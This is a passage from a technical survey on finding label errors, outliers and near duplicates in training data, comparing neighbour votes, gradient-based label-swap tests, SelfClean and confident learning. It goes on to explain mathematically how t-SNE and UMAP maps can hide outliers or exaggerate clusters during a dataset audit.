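The left-hand side is the sine of the angle between *u* and *v*. The bound is loose. In the 20% case, the bound is 0.92, while the true value is 0.12. In the 40% case, the denominator is negative, so the bound gives no guarantee.

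When wrong labels come from many classes, they pull *u* in different directions, so FINE can tolerate more of them. Kim and colleagues applied FINE repeatedly during training and trained the model only on the examples it classified as correctly labelled. With 80% of the CIFAR-10 labels changed at random, test accuracy was 69.4%, compared with 53.8% for ordinary training. The directions are also quick to compute, since 1% of the data gave nearly the same ones.

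### How training on wrong labels hides them

Both methods fail if the network has memorised the wrong labels. To output "dog" for a mislabelled cat, the network has to give the cat a representation that its last layer classifies as a dog. Training therefore moves the cat's representation in among those of the dogs, as in Dey and Islam's test with flipped labels. Its neighbours then have the same label, and it aligns well with the dog direction.

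In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained an ImageNet-pretrained network on CIFAR-10 with three sets of human labels. They counted how many images a ten-neighbour vote flagged after 2 and 40 passes through the data. By the end, the network reproduced at least 99% of the wrong labels in its predictions.

| Labels | Actually wrong | Vote, 2 passes | Vote, 40 passes | Label-swap, 40 passes |
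|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined from three annotators | 8.3% | 9.0% | 0.9% | 4.5% |
| One annotator | 16.5% | 17.6% | 3.1% | 11.8% |
| Worst of three annotators | 39.4% | 45.0% | 9.0% | 28.9% |

(The last column is Li and colleagues' own method, described below.)

After 40 passes through the training data, the class nearest to a mislabelled example, excluding the one it was assigned, was its true class at most 8% of the time in the image tests. On CIFAR-10 that is below the 11% expected by chance, so training had pushed the images away from their true classes.

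Using an early checkpoint avoids most of this because networks tend to learn common patterns before they memorise exceptions. But with an early checkpoint, the neighbour vote also flags some correct labels. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it flagged 10% of the examples after two passes, although none of the labels were wrong. Someone who takes over a finished model may also have no early checkpoint.

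Representations from a network trained without the labels avoid the problem. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same ten-neighbour vote on the outputs of a network trained on the human CIFAR-10 labels, the F1 was 56%. It was 82% on representations from a network of the same type trained without labels.

Li and colleagues found that the final model also retains traces of its wrong labels in its gradients. Let $g_i(y)$ be the gradient of the loss for example *i* with label *y*, taken over weights in the last few blocks of the network. They divide its absolute values by their sum,

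$$q_i(y)=\frac{|g_i(y)|}{\|g_i(y)\|_1},$$

and average the result over each class. Their label-swap test finds the other class whose average is most similar to $q_i$, relabels the example as that class, recomputes $q_i$, and flags the example if it now fits better than before.

The gradient becomes small once the model memorises a label, but dividing by the sum removes the effect of size. The normalised gradient depends partly on activations in earlier blocks, which training changes less than the final representation, so the gradient for a cat labelled "dog" still partly resembles that for a cat.

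On the worst human labels, the test found 72% of the errors after 40 passes, and 97% of the examples it flagged were mislabelled. Its AUROC was 0.965, compared with 0.758 for the neighbour vote and 0.757 for the loss. Without the division, the test's AUROC fell to 0.784. The test did worse on text, averaging an AUROC of 0.723 over nine combinations of model and dataset, although the neighbour vote was close to chance there at 0.534.

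### SelfClean

SelfClean also trains its network only on the dataset itself, without the labels. Gröger and colleagues used two training methods, SimCLR and DINO, and DINO worked better. All of SelfClean's scores use the cosine distance $\mathrm{dist}(a,b)=(1-\mathrm{sim}(a,b))/2$, which lies between 0 and 1.

To find off-topic images, SelfClean starts with every image as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose closest members are nearest to each other. An image, or a small group, that joins a larger cluster late ranks as suspicious. To find near duplicates, it ranks all pairs of images by distance. To find label errors, it takes the distance $m_=$ to the nearest image with the same label and the distance $m_{\ne}$ to the nearest image with a different label, and computes

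$$s=\frac{m_{\ne}^2}{m_=^2+m_{\ne}^2}.$$

A low score suggests a label error. If a cat labelled "dog" is 0.10 from the nearest cat and 0.30 from the nearest dog, its score is 0.01/(0.09 + 0.01) = 0.10. With the correct label it would be 0.90. Since the score depends on only one image with the same label and one with a different label, a second cat nearby that is also labelled "dog" can hide the error, whereas a ten-neighbour vote would still flag it.

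Gröger and colleagues tested the scores by adding known faults to STL-10, VinDr (X-rays labelled by body part) and DDI (photographs of skin diseases). The table shows the average precision for finding label errors after they changed 5% of the labels at random. Both middle columns use representations from a network trained with labels on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Confident learning | SelfClean, ImageNet network | SelfClean, own network |
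|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 41.6% | 77.6% | 54.2% |
| VinDr | 79.0% | 84.6% | 88.1% |
| DDI | 11.0% | 11.6% | 13.5% |

On the two medical datasets, the network trained on the dataset did best, but the skin photographs were hard for every method.

SelfClean's own network had a much larger advantage over the ImageNet network for off-topic images. When Gröger and colleagues added X-rays to STL-10, SelfClean's AUROC was 98.4% with its own network and 11.4% with the ImageNet network. A score that far below chance means that SelfClean ranked the X-rays as more typical than the ordinary photographs, probably because the X-rays lay close together and merged early.

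A high AUROC can be misleading when detecting near duplicates because there are so many pairs of images. STL-10 with 250 added duplicates has nearly 14 million pairs. SelfClean's AUROC for detecting altered copies of VinDr X-rays was 98.5%, but its average precision was only 0.4%.

No single way of training the network was best for finding off-topic images, label errors and near duplicates. In the STL-10 test, the dataset's own network did better on off-topic images and the ImageNet network did better on label errors. For near duplicates, the dataset's own network had an average precision of 47.1%, compared with 6.1% for the ImageNet network. Leaving out the comparison of small and large crops during training raised average precision for label errors from 24.8% to 39.6% but lowered it for off-topic images from 27.4% to 2.8%.

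Errors that were already in the data were harder to find. SelfClean's average precision in finding known label errors was 8.4% on ImageNet and 47.8% on Food-101N, a set of food photographs from the web. The best competing methods reached 4.3% and 30.7%. Gröger and colleagues also asked people to compare the 50 highest-ranked images with 50 random ones on four datasets. The top 50 contained significantly more real problems in nine of twelve comparisons.

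SelfClean can also set its cutoffs automatically. In this mode, it estimated that 14.8% of the images in Fitzpatrick17k, another set of skin photographs, are near duplicates, many of them probably the same illustration taken from different web pages. Removing the problem images from the test data lowered a nearest-neighbour classifier's F1 score by 4.1 percentage points, presumably because some test images had copies in the training data.

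### Confident learning and training dynamics

Other methods need neither a projection nor a neighbour search and work with a classifier's predictions. Confident learning, which Northcutt and colleagues used to find errors in well-known test sets, usually splits the data into parts and predicts each part with a classifier trained on the others. For each class *k*, it then computes a threshold

$$t_k=\text{average of } \hat p_{i,k}\text{ over all examples labelled } k,$$

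where $\hat p_{i,k}$ is the predicted probability that example *i* belongs to class *k*. If cats have an average "cat" probability of 0.6, an image labelled "dog" with a "cat" probability of 0.65 and a low "dog" probability counts as a likely cat. From a table of such counts, the method estimates how many dogs are really cats, and so on for every pair of classes, and flags that many.

Methods based on training dynamics instead follow each example while a single network trains on all the data. A mislabelled example typically spends the early passes with a prediction that contradicts its label. In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) got the most consistent results by averaging the predicted probabilities $\bar p_i$ over all passes and computing the margin

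$$S_i=\max_{k\ne y_i}\log\bar p_{i,k}-\log\bar p_{i,y_i},$$

which is positive if some other class is on average more likely than the recorded label.

In the benchmark, each method flags exactly as many examples as there are errors, so the share of errors missed equals the share of flags that are wrong.

| Data and errors | Average margin | Loss after last pass | Confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|
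| CIFAR-10, 20% at random | 7.2% | 9.0% | 9.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% into one other class | 6.1% | 13.3% | 33.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% at random | 9.5% | 12.6% | 13.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% into one other class | 17.7% | 49.3% | 63.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 9% human errors | 23.4% | 33.9% | 37.4% |
| Clothing1M, 38% web errors | 28.4% | 32.3% | 38.4% |
| Food-101N, 18.5% web errors | 35.1% | 43.8% | 44.7% |

(The last column is the variant that sets a quota for each class. Another variant missed only 38% in the fourth row.)

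Real label errors were harder to find than random ones here too. Extra training so that each example was predicted by a network that hadn't seen it didn't consistently help most methods.

Pickler and colleagues left out neighbour-based methods, but Srikanth, Irvin and colleagues (2023) included one, SimiFeat, in *An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets*. They gave every method the same CLIP network. On human CIFAR-10 labels, SimiFeat reached an F1 of 0.884 and confident learning 0.881. TracIn, which measures how strongly an example's own gradient would reduce its loss at several checkpoints, reached 0.914. Confident learning applied to a simple classifier trained on fixed CLIP representations beat SimiFeat on all six kinds of artificial error but lost to it on both sets of human labels.

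Srikanth and colleagues attribute most of SimiFeat's success to CLIP and the altered copies, because CLIP did about as well without any neighbours, by choosing the class name that best matched each picture. The altered copies alone raised SimiFeat's F1 by more than 0.065 in every test. But the case against the neighbour vote is weaker than they suggest. They report that SimiFeat's average lead over CLIP alone was 0.023, but the lead calculated from the scores in their table is 0.064. The two were nearly equal on random errors, and SimiFeat led by 0.17 on errors between classes that look alike.

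In the newest comparison, Li and colleagues tested label-swap against confident learning on 11 sets of noisy image labels. Confident learning had a slightly higher average AUROC (0.969 against 0.958) and estimated the error rate more accurately. Label-swap wrongly flagged fewer correctly labelled examples, with an average precision of 94% against 85%. Removing the flagged examples and retraining raised average test accuracy from 77.3% to about 90% with either method. Confident learning needed four more training runs, which took about 23 minutes, while label-swap checked 5,000 images in 14 seconds.

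### Random and systematic errors

All these methods assume that, among similar examples, the correct label is more common than any particular wrong one. Random errors rarely violate this, even when there are many. If 60% of cats are mislabelled, with the errors spread evenly over nine other classes, "cat" is still by far their most common label. SimiFeat's F1 in that situation was 97%.

Suppose an annotator has labelled every hairless cat "dog". The hairless cats lie close together, so each has ten neighbours labelled "dog" and gets a perfect score of 1. This agreement isn't independent evidence, because all the labels come from the same mistake. In the two-class calculation above, the chance of a correct vote is 75% when 40% of the labels in a neighbourhood are wrong, 25% when 60% are wrong, and about 1% when 80% are wrong. Predictions on held-out data don't solve this either, because a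 classifier trained on some of the hairless "dogs" will give the others the same label.

Most benchmarks don't test what happens when the correct label loses its majority. When researchers relabel examples from one class as one particular other class, they usually relabel only 20% to 40% of them. Srikanth and colleagues instead gave images the wrong label that a classifier scored highest. When they changed 60% of the labels this way, CLIP alone did far better than any method that used the recorded labels.

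Real datasets do contain systematic label errors. One example is RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed every page and found about 10.5% of the labels wrong, from 1.5% of résumés to 31.3% of letters. Yet the best published model's predictions match 98.8% of the recorded test labels. If the test pages have the same error rate, the model can differ from the wrong label on at most 1.2% of pages, so it must reproduce the wrong label on at least 9.3%, or nearly nine in ten of the errors. Some test pages have a near duplicate in the training data, which may carry the same wrong label, but only 35.2% do. So most of the errors seem to follow patterns that a model can learn, and an audit that looks for disagreement with a model's predictions would miss them.

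Finding such errors requires information beyond the recorded labels. The original release of RVL-CDIP did not define its categories, so Larson and Leach had to write criteria before they could judge the labels. If a dataset is too large to review in full, an auditor could group similar examples and check a few from every group, including groups whose labels all agree.

Human errors often fall between these extremes. In the human labels for CIFAR-100, 35% of the errors confuse closely related classes, such as two kinds of tree. After 40 passes, Li and colleagues' label-swap test detected 28% of these errors and 54% of the other errors.

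### Reducing dimensions before the neighbour search

Neighbour-based audits usually search the full representations. Few studies seem to have tested whether shortening them first helps find label errors, although related experiments give some indication.

The closest experiment is from Di Salvo, Doerrich and colleagues (2024), in *An Embedding is Worth a Thousand Noisy Labels*, who classified new images by their nearest neighbours in a training set with some wrong labels. They shortened DINOv2 representations of 1,024 numbers with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a linear projection that separates the labelled classes as far as possible relative to the spread within each. LDA produces at most one dimension fewer than there are classes, so ten classes leave at most nine numbers. Wrong labels distort the projection, so they first left out examples whose label disagreed with the vote of their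 neighbours, using as many as 51 neighbours. This filtering improved classification with representations a tenth and a hundredth of the original size. Because they filtered before projecting, the experiment doesn't show whether projecting first would make the neighbour check better or worse.

PCA doesn't use labels, so wrong ones can't distort it, but it may discard too much information. *Statistical exploration of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2022) simulated 250 points from ten groups in 10,000 dimensions. Nearest-neighbour classification was most accurate with about ten principal components, and the study found that keeping too few could do serious harm. *Efficient Nearest Neighbor based Uncertainty Estimation for Natural Language Processing Tasks* (2024) used neighbours to judge how far to trust a language model's predictions, and its results got worse when PCA reduced the representations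 to 128 or 64 dimensions.

The risk that dimensionality reduction hides label errors is probably greatest between similar classes. For example, the leading components may separate animals from vehicles, while a later one separates cats from dogs. If PCA drops that later component, cats and dogs mix, and a cat labelled "dog" can no longer be detected from its neighbours' labels. A projection that only reorders neighbours within a class does no harm, because their labels are the same.

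An auditor can test this on the dataset being audited by changing a few hundred labels and comparing how many of them the neighbour check finds with and without the projection. The auditor should change each label to a similar class, because random changes are easier to find than most real errors.

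## How t-SNE and UMAP distort outliers and clusters

Projecting representations to two dimensions discards far more information than reducing them to 64 or 128, but people can look at the result. The usual tools for this, t-SNE and UMAP, distort most longer distances to keep near neighbours together. This is a problem for an auditor looking for outliers, because only their long distances from other points set them apart.

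### How t-SNE draws a map

The computer scientists van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) introduced t-SNE in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*. It begins by turning distances into affinities. Example *i* first gives every other example *j* a weight that shrinks with the distance between them,

$$h_{ij}=e^{-\|x_j-x_i\|^2/(2\sigma_i^2)}.$$

Its affinity for *j* is that weight as a share of all the weights it gives,

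$$p_{j|i}=\frac{h_{ij}}{\sum_{m\ne i}h_{im}},$$

so each example has a total affinity of 1, which it divides among all the others, with most of it going to the nearest. The width $\sigma_i$ sets how fast the affinity falls with distance. t-SNE chooses a separate width for every example so that they all have the same perplexity,

$$\mathrm{Perp}_i=2^{H_i},\qquad H_i=-\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}.$$

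Perplexity is an effective number of neighbours. An example that divided its affinity evenly among 30 others would have a perplexity of 30. The user chooses the perplexity, and t-SNE adjusts each $\sigma_i$ until example $i$ has that perplexity.

Two examples can have different affinities for each other, so t-SNE averages them:

$$p_{ij}=\frac{p_{j|i}+p_{i|j}}{2n}.$$

On the map, where example *i* has the position $y_i$, the affinities follow a different formula,

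$$q_{ij}=\frac{(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\ne l}(1+\|y_k-y_l\|^2)^{-1}}.$$

t-SNE then moves the points in small steps to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{i\ne j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}},$$

which is zero when the affinities on the map equal those in the data. The divergence has many local minima, so the final map can depend on where the points started.

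The map affinities fall off much more slowly with distance than the data affinities. If $2\sigma_i^2=1$, a neighbour 3 units away gets only 1/2,981 of the affinity of a neighbour 1 unit away. To reproduce that ratio on a map where the nearer neighbour is 1 unit away, t-SNE would have to put the farther one 77 units away. Real maps don't spread points that far apart, since pairs with such low affinity hardly affect the divergence, but the formula still favours wide gaps between groups.

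The divergence also penalises the two kinds of mistake unequally. A pair with $p_{ij}=0.01$ and $q_{ij}=0.001$, which the map has placed too far apart, adds 0.023. A pair with the values swapped, which the map has placed too close together, adds −0.0023. This second mistake is penalised only indirectly, because all the $q_{ij}$ sum to 1 and a larger value for this pair leaves less for the others. t-SNE therefore puts more weight on keeping neighbours together than on keeping non-neighbours apart.

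### What UMAP does differently

UMAP, which McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) describe in *UMAP: Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection for Dimension Reduction*, starts from a graph that links each example to its *k* nearest neighbours. Let $d_{ij}$ be the distance between two examples and $\rho_i$ the distance from example *i* to its nearest neighbour. The link from *i* to *j* has the weight

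$$v_{j|i}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\max(0,\,d_{ij}-\rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right),$$

with $\sigma_i$ chosen so that the weights of the *k* links add up to $\log_2 k$. UMAP combines the weights in the two directions as

$$v_{ij}=v_{j|i}+v_{i|j}-v_{j|i}\,v_{i|j}.$$

On the map, the corresponding weight is $w_{ij}=(1+a\|y_i-y_j\|^{2b})^{-1}$, where *a* is about 1.93 and *b* about 0.79 by default. UMAP arranges the points to reduce the cross-entropy

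$$\sum_{i\ne j}\left[v_{ij}\log\frac{v_{ij}}{w_{ij}}+(1-v_{ij})\log\frac{1-v_{ij}}{1-w_{ij}}\right].$$

The first term pulls linked examples together, and the second pushes unlinked ones apart. Unlike t-SNE, UMAP doesn't divide by a sum over all pairs, so it can work on one link at a time. It pulls the two linked examples together and pushes one of them away from a few randomly chosen examples. This makes UMAP fast. In McInnes and colleagues' tests, it mapped the 70,000 MNIST digits in 87 seconds, while a standard version of t-SNE took 1,450 seconds.

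UMAP pulls points together more strongly than t-SNE does, so its clusters are tighter and more pronounced (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025, *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*). The user can also set how closely points may pack together, a setting McInnes and colleagues call "essentially aesthetic". A very compact cluster on a UMAP map therefore doesn't mean that its members are unusually alike, and an auditor who reads it as a sign of near duplicates or a shared trigger may be misinterpreting the effect of a plotting choice.

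### Why a distant example lands among ordinary ones

Suppose a folder of photographs also contains a presentation slide, and look at the slide's affinities for four photographs. If the slide lay among the photographs, its squared distances to them might be 1, 2, 3 and 4. Now move it 100 units away, at right angles to every direction in which the photographs differ. By Pythagoras, each squared distance grows by 10,000. With $2\sigma^2=1$, the affinities before the move are

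$$\frac{(e^{-1},\,e^{-2},\,e^{-3},\,e^{-4})}{e^{-1}+e^{-2}+e^{-3}+e^{-4}}\approx(0.64,\ 0.24,\ 0.09,\ 0.03).$$

The move multiplies every exponential by $e^{-10{,}000}$. This factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels and leaves the slide's own affinities unchanged. The perplexity also stays the same (about 2.6), so t-SNE keeps the same σ.

The photographs' affinities for the slide do fall almost to zero, because each photograph is much closer to other photographs. But averaging the affinities in the two directions only halves the slide's total affinity. An average example has a total affinity of 1/*n* for the others, and even the most extreme outlier has at least 1/(2*n*).

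UMAP has the same blind spot in a slightly different form, since it subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbour.

| Distances to the four nearest neighbours | UMAP weights with *k* = 4 |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 7 | 1.00, 0.65, 0.27, 0.08 |
| 100, 101, 103, 106 | 1.00, 0.65, 0.27, 0.08 |

The strongest link always has a weight of 1, and combining the two directions doesn't weaken it. If the neighbour has no link back, the result is 1 + 0 − 0, which is still 1.

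Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that there is a limit to how extreme an outlier can be on a t-SNE map. They measure this by dividing the width of the empty gap between the outlier and all the other points by the diameter of those other points (or by 1, if the diameter is less than 1). Whatever the data, the result can't exceed about 3.27 on a finished t-SNE map with many points.

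The proof compares the outlier's total affinity in the data with its total on the map. The total in the data is at least 1/(2*n*). If the map put the outlier ten diameters away from a widely spread group, its total there would be at most about 1/(100*n*), a fiftieth as much. The pull towards the group would then outweigh the push away from it, so t-SNE would still be moving the point inwards.

An outlier at the bound would still be easy to notice, because it would be three diameters away from all the other points. In the paper's experiments, though, t-SNE rarely gave an outlier a number above 0.2, and it sometimes put the outlier in the middle of the other points, where the number is 0.

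Their test on fraud data shows what this can do to an audit. They took 5,050 financial records with 30 numbers each, of which 50 were fraudulent. In the full data, a gap separated every fraudulent record from the regular ones. The t-SNE map mixed the fraudulent records in with the regular ones, whereas a PCA plot kept most of them apart. (PCA can do this only if the outliers lie along the components it keeps.)

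Bergam and colleagues represented each of 2,225 BBC news articles by 1,024 numbers and added 1,100 artificial outliers with outlier numbers between 0.8 and 1. Outliers then made up a third of the points on the map, but the clusters for the five news topics remained as clear as before. An auditor looking at such a map would miss the outliers.

UMAP also hid distant outliers by tending to put them deep inside clusters, while t-SNE often left them at the edge. UMAP's stronger pull and its full-weight links may explain the difference. An auditor might still find some outliers by inspecting the edges of clusters on a t-SNE map, but this is less likely to work with UMAP.

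If the slide is labeled "dog" and the map places it among cats, this outlier looks like a mislabeled cat. An auditor who trusts the map might relabel it "cat" when the right decision is to remove it.

t-SNE can distort small groups in the same way if they have fewer members than the perplexity. Suppose ten poisoned samples lie far from the other 4,990 examples in a class, and the perplexity is 30. Each poisoned sample has only nine companions, so however large the gap is, t-SNE must widen σ until some of the sample's affinity goes to the clean examples. By the entropy formula, that share must be at least 13%. A perplexity below nine would let the group stay separate, but low values also tend to split ordinary groups.

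### Clusters that look stronger than they are

The same cancellation applies to a whole dataset. If every squared distance grows by the same constant, the affinities don't change, so t-SNE can produce exactly the same maps.

If two groups have a distance of 1 between members of the same group and 3 between members of different groups, their silhouette score is (3 − 1)/3, or 0.67. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance changes the distances to 31.64 and 31.76 and lowers the score to 0.004. The data then has almost no cluster structure, but the t-SNE map does not change.

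Bergam and colleagues proved that this is possible for any dataset with clusters. They also showed that, for every silhouette score between 0 and 1, some dataset with that score has a best possible map with perfect clusters. To demonstrate the effect on real data, they took measurements of 2,638 blood cells and made all the distances between cells nearly equal without changing their order. The t-SNE map of the altered data was practically indistinguishable from the original map, although the clusters in the altered data were far weaker.

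Auditors often reduce the dimension of representations with PCA before running t-SNE. The maps then no longer match exactly, but Bergam and colleagues could still produce similar maps from data with very different cluster strengths. The added constant can change UMAP's maps too. On the altered cell data, the clusters moved but looked as distinct as before.

t-SNE and UMAP maps can cause false alarms in an audit. A small, isolated cluster at the edge of a class may look like strong evidence of a planted group even when its members differ very little from the rest of the class. The width of the gap on the map isn't enough to show whether the group is distinct, so the auditor needs to measure the separation in the full representations.

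The same property may also help filter noise out of the map, as Bergam and colleagues point out. Random noise in many dimensions adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance, and adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the t-SNE map. When they sampled two groups in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances became more alike as the number of dimensions grew, but the maps still showed the two groups.

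t-SNE can't filter out all the noise. With 4,096 dimensions and noise of variance 1 in each, the noise adds an average of 8,192 to the squared distance between two points, with a standard deviation of about 181. t-SNE removes the average, but the variation remains and can hide a small difference between groups.

Linderman and Steinerberger, and separately Arora, Hu and Kothari, proved that t-SNE shows real clusters if they are roughly round and far enough apart. A poisoned group that meets these conditions should therefore appear on the map. This fits the maps by Huang and colleagues, where images with a trigger formed their own cluster once a network had learned the backdoor.

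These results don't cover less cleanly separated groups. Bergam and colleagues cite work by Yang and others in which t-SNE, even after some tuning, didn't properly show the clear clusters in real datasets that fail the conditions. So the presence or absence of islands on a map doesn't prove whether the data contain distinct groups.

### Maps that change when the data barely do

When all the distances between points are nearly equal, tiny differences determine the map. Bergam and colleagues proved that any two maps t-SNE can produce with the same number of points can come from two datasets whose squared distances differ by an arbitrarily small percentage. In a demonstration with 200 points, changes of at most 1% produced strikingly different maps. UMAP was also very unstable on these data. High-dimensional representations can come close to having equal distances, because distances tend to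 become similar as the number of dimensions grows.

Less contrived changes to the data can also distort the maps. In *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction*, Hasan, Jo and Fujiwara (2026) resampled five datasets, added noise to them or duplicated some of their outliers, and redrew the maps. On a set of blood cells, duplicates amounting to 2% of the data made t-SNE compress one cluster and scatter the members of one class among those of another. On a set of worm cells, a little noise made t-SNE collapse some of the visible paths of cell development towards the centre. Duplicating only 1% of the worm cell data also hid most of these paths in the PCA plot.

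Researchers disagree about whether t-SNE or UMAP is more stable. McInnes and colleagues compared maps of small samples with a map of the full dataset of a million cell measurements, and found UMAP much more consistent. Hasan and colleagues found that distances on UMAP maps varied much more between resampled versions of the data than distances on t-SNE maps did. The two teams used different datasets and measures, so both results could be right.

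UMAP makes random choices, so it can produce different maps from the same data. In *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025), one UMAP map of a collection of fibre tracts showed points from one class in the middle of another, but a second map with the same settings did not.

UMAP can also find shapes in pure noise, particularly when the dataset is small or *k* is low. McInnes and colleagues compare this to seeing constellations in the stars, and they advise care with fewer than 500 examples. In an audit, reviewers would then inspect a group of examples that have nothing in common. Redrawing the map several times, with a different random seed and a small sample left out each time, would expose many of these false groups, since a group that appears only once is poor evidence of real structure.

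### One example that hides two clusters

The most extreme instability that Bergam and colleagues found came from adding a single point. They drew 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clear clusters. When they added a point at the mean of all the data, the clusters disappeared from the map. The same happened with 1,000 and 5,000 points.

This happens because, in a space with many dimensions, almost every member of a group is closer to the group's centre than to any other member. If the variance is 1 in each of 2,000 dimensions, two members of the same group are typically √4,000, or about 63, units apart, but each is only √2,000, or about 45, units from the centre. Unless the centres of two groups are more than about 89 units apart, a point halfway between them is the nearest neighbour of almost every example in both groups, which reduces the affinity between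 members of the same group.

Lower perplexities make this worse. At a perplexity of 1, all of each example's affinity goes to its nearest neighbour, so t-SNE attaches every example only to the central point. Bergam and colleagues proved that, in this extreme case, t-SNE can't distinguish data with a silhouette score of 0.42 from data with no clusters.

The damage also occurred with more ordinary settings in the news-article test. Bergam and colleagues added 220 points, about a tenth of the number of articles, making each by averaging a cluster centre with a mixture of random articles. This roughly halved the silhouette score of the five topics on the map. Adding five times as many distant outliers had not caused similar damage.

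UMAP reacted less strongly to a single central point, although several of them could still change the shape of its clusters considerably.

This distortion makes an auditor miss a real group. A poisoned cluster could merge with the clean examples because of one unrelated item whose representation lies near the average. PCA is almost unaffected, because a point at the mean adds no variance in any direction. The auditor can also find such an item by counting how often each example appears among the nearest neighbours of the others, then leave out any example with an extreme count and redraw the map.

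### Why two dimensions can't keep every neighbourhood

These failures lead to two kinds of error on a map. False neighbours are points that are close on the map but far apart in the data, like the slide and the photographs around it. Missing neighbours are close in the data but far apart on the map. The UMAP maps of MNIST in *EmbedOR* (2025) have missing neighbours, because they place the 1s far from the 4s and 7s although some of these digits look very similar.

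False neighbours can hide an outlier or make a correct label look wrong. Missing neighbours can split a harmless class in two, so that one part looks like a planted group. They can also break a real poisoned group into pieces that don't look suspicious.

Better optimisation can't remove all these errors. Suppose two examples on a map are neighbours if they are less than a distance *r* apart. If the directions from an example to two of its neighbours differ by at most 60°, those two are also less than *r* apart, so they are neighbours of each other. An example in the plane can therefore have at most five neighbours that aren't neighbours of one another. The central point in the experiment above was close to hundreds of points that were not especially close to each other.

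Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, studied the general problem by treating the data as a graph with a link between every pair of neighbours. A map preserves the graph if linked points are less than *r* apart and unlinked points are at least α*r* apart. With α = 1, a reader could recover every link by measuring distances on the map. Smaller values of α allow some unlinked points to be closer together than some linked points.

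For all but a vanishing share of graphs with *n* points, they proved that the number of dimensions needed is at least

$$\frac{\log n-2\log 2}{2\log(8/\alpha)}.$$

This grows without limit as the dataset grows, so no fixed number of dimensions is enough, whichever method draws the map.

A typical graph in this sense links about half of all pairs, far more than a graph of each example's few nearest neighbours. Snoeck and colleagues therefore also considered graphs in which every point has the same small number of links. Most of these still need on the order of $\log n/\log\log n$ dimensions.

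The constants in these bounds are small, so the bounds are weak for datasets of ordinary size. The theorem covers curved and other unusual spaces, and it uses a general measure of dimension under which the plane has dimension 3. With α = 1 and ten links per point, the bound doesn't exceed 3 until there are about 50 million points. An older result that the paper cites is much stronger for ordinary flat space and typical dense graphs. It shows that recovering every link takes at least *n*/15 dimensions, or 334 for 5,000 points.

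Clustered data are easier to embed if some overlap between neighbours and non-neighbours is acceptable. Snoeck and colleagues' bound for graphs with *k* clusters then falls from log *n* towards log *k* as the clusters become more distinct. Such a map may keep the clusters but scramble the neighbours inside each one. An auditor checking labels can use it to see which broad group an example belongs to, but should take the votes of the example's ten nearest neighbours from the full representations.

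### Measuring how far to trust a map

Two common scores count the false and missing neighbours on a map. For each example *i*, let $U_k(i)$ be the set of false neighbours, meaning the examples among its *k* nearest on the map but not among its *k* nearest in the data. Let $V_k(i)$ be the set of missing neighbours, which are among the *k* nearest in the data but not on the map. The formulas for trustworthiness *T* and continuity *C*, as they appear in *Novel Online Dimensionality Reduction Method with Improved Topology Representing*, are

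$$T(k)=1-\frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\in U_k(i)}\big(r_{ij}-k\big),$$

$$C(k)=1-\frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\in V_k(i)}\big(\hat r_{ij}-k\big).$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is the rank of *j* when the other examples are sorted by their distance from *i* in the data, and $\hat r_{ij}$ is its rank on the map. False neighbours lower trustworthiness, and missing neighbours lower continuity. Both scores are 1 when there are no errors, and an error lowers the score more when the neighbour's rank is further off.

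t-SNE generally did better than UMAP on both measures in Hasan and colleagues' tests. But averages like these can stay high even when the map hides what an auditor is looking for. Suppose a dataset has 999 photographs and one very distant slide, and the map puts the slide next to its ten nearest photographs in the original data. The slide's own neighbours add no error to either score, because the scores use ranks and ignore distances. Each of the ten photographs gains one false neighbour, the slide, which ranks 999th by true distance from that photograph and so adds a penalty of 999 − 10 = 989. If the map is otherwise perfect, its trustworthiness with *k* = 10 is 0.999, and its continuity is higher still.

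Scores for single examples are more useful here. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, based two of them on how the map would respond if one representation changed. They hold all the other points still and find the best map position for a representation *x*,

$$f(x)=\arg\min_y L(y;x),$$

where *L* is the loss with the example at position *y*. This extends the map to representations that are not in the dataset, and the extended map turns out to have jumps. As a representation moves gradually from one cluster to another, its position on the map can stay with the first cluster and then leap to the second.

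Their perturbation score for example *i* measures such leaps. It is the largest movement on the map when the representation shifts by a fixed step *h* in one of several directions *e*:

$$\max_e\,\|f(x_i+he)-f(x_i)\|.$$

A high score means that the map could almost as easily have placed the example somewhere else. It is therefore a sign of possible false separation, where the map puts borderline examples in one cluster or another and leaves a clean gap between the clusters.

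The singularity score is $1/\lambda_{\min}$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of *L* at the example's position. It is high when the loss is nearly flat in some direction, so that a tiny change in the data can move the point far. High scores throughout a map are a sign of fractures, which are breaks in a group that is continuous in the data. Fractures are common at low perplexities, and Liu and colleagues suggest using the scores to choose a perplexity high enough to avoid most of them.

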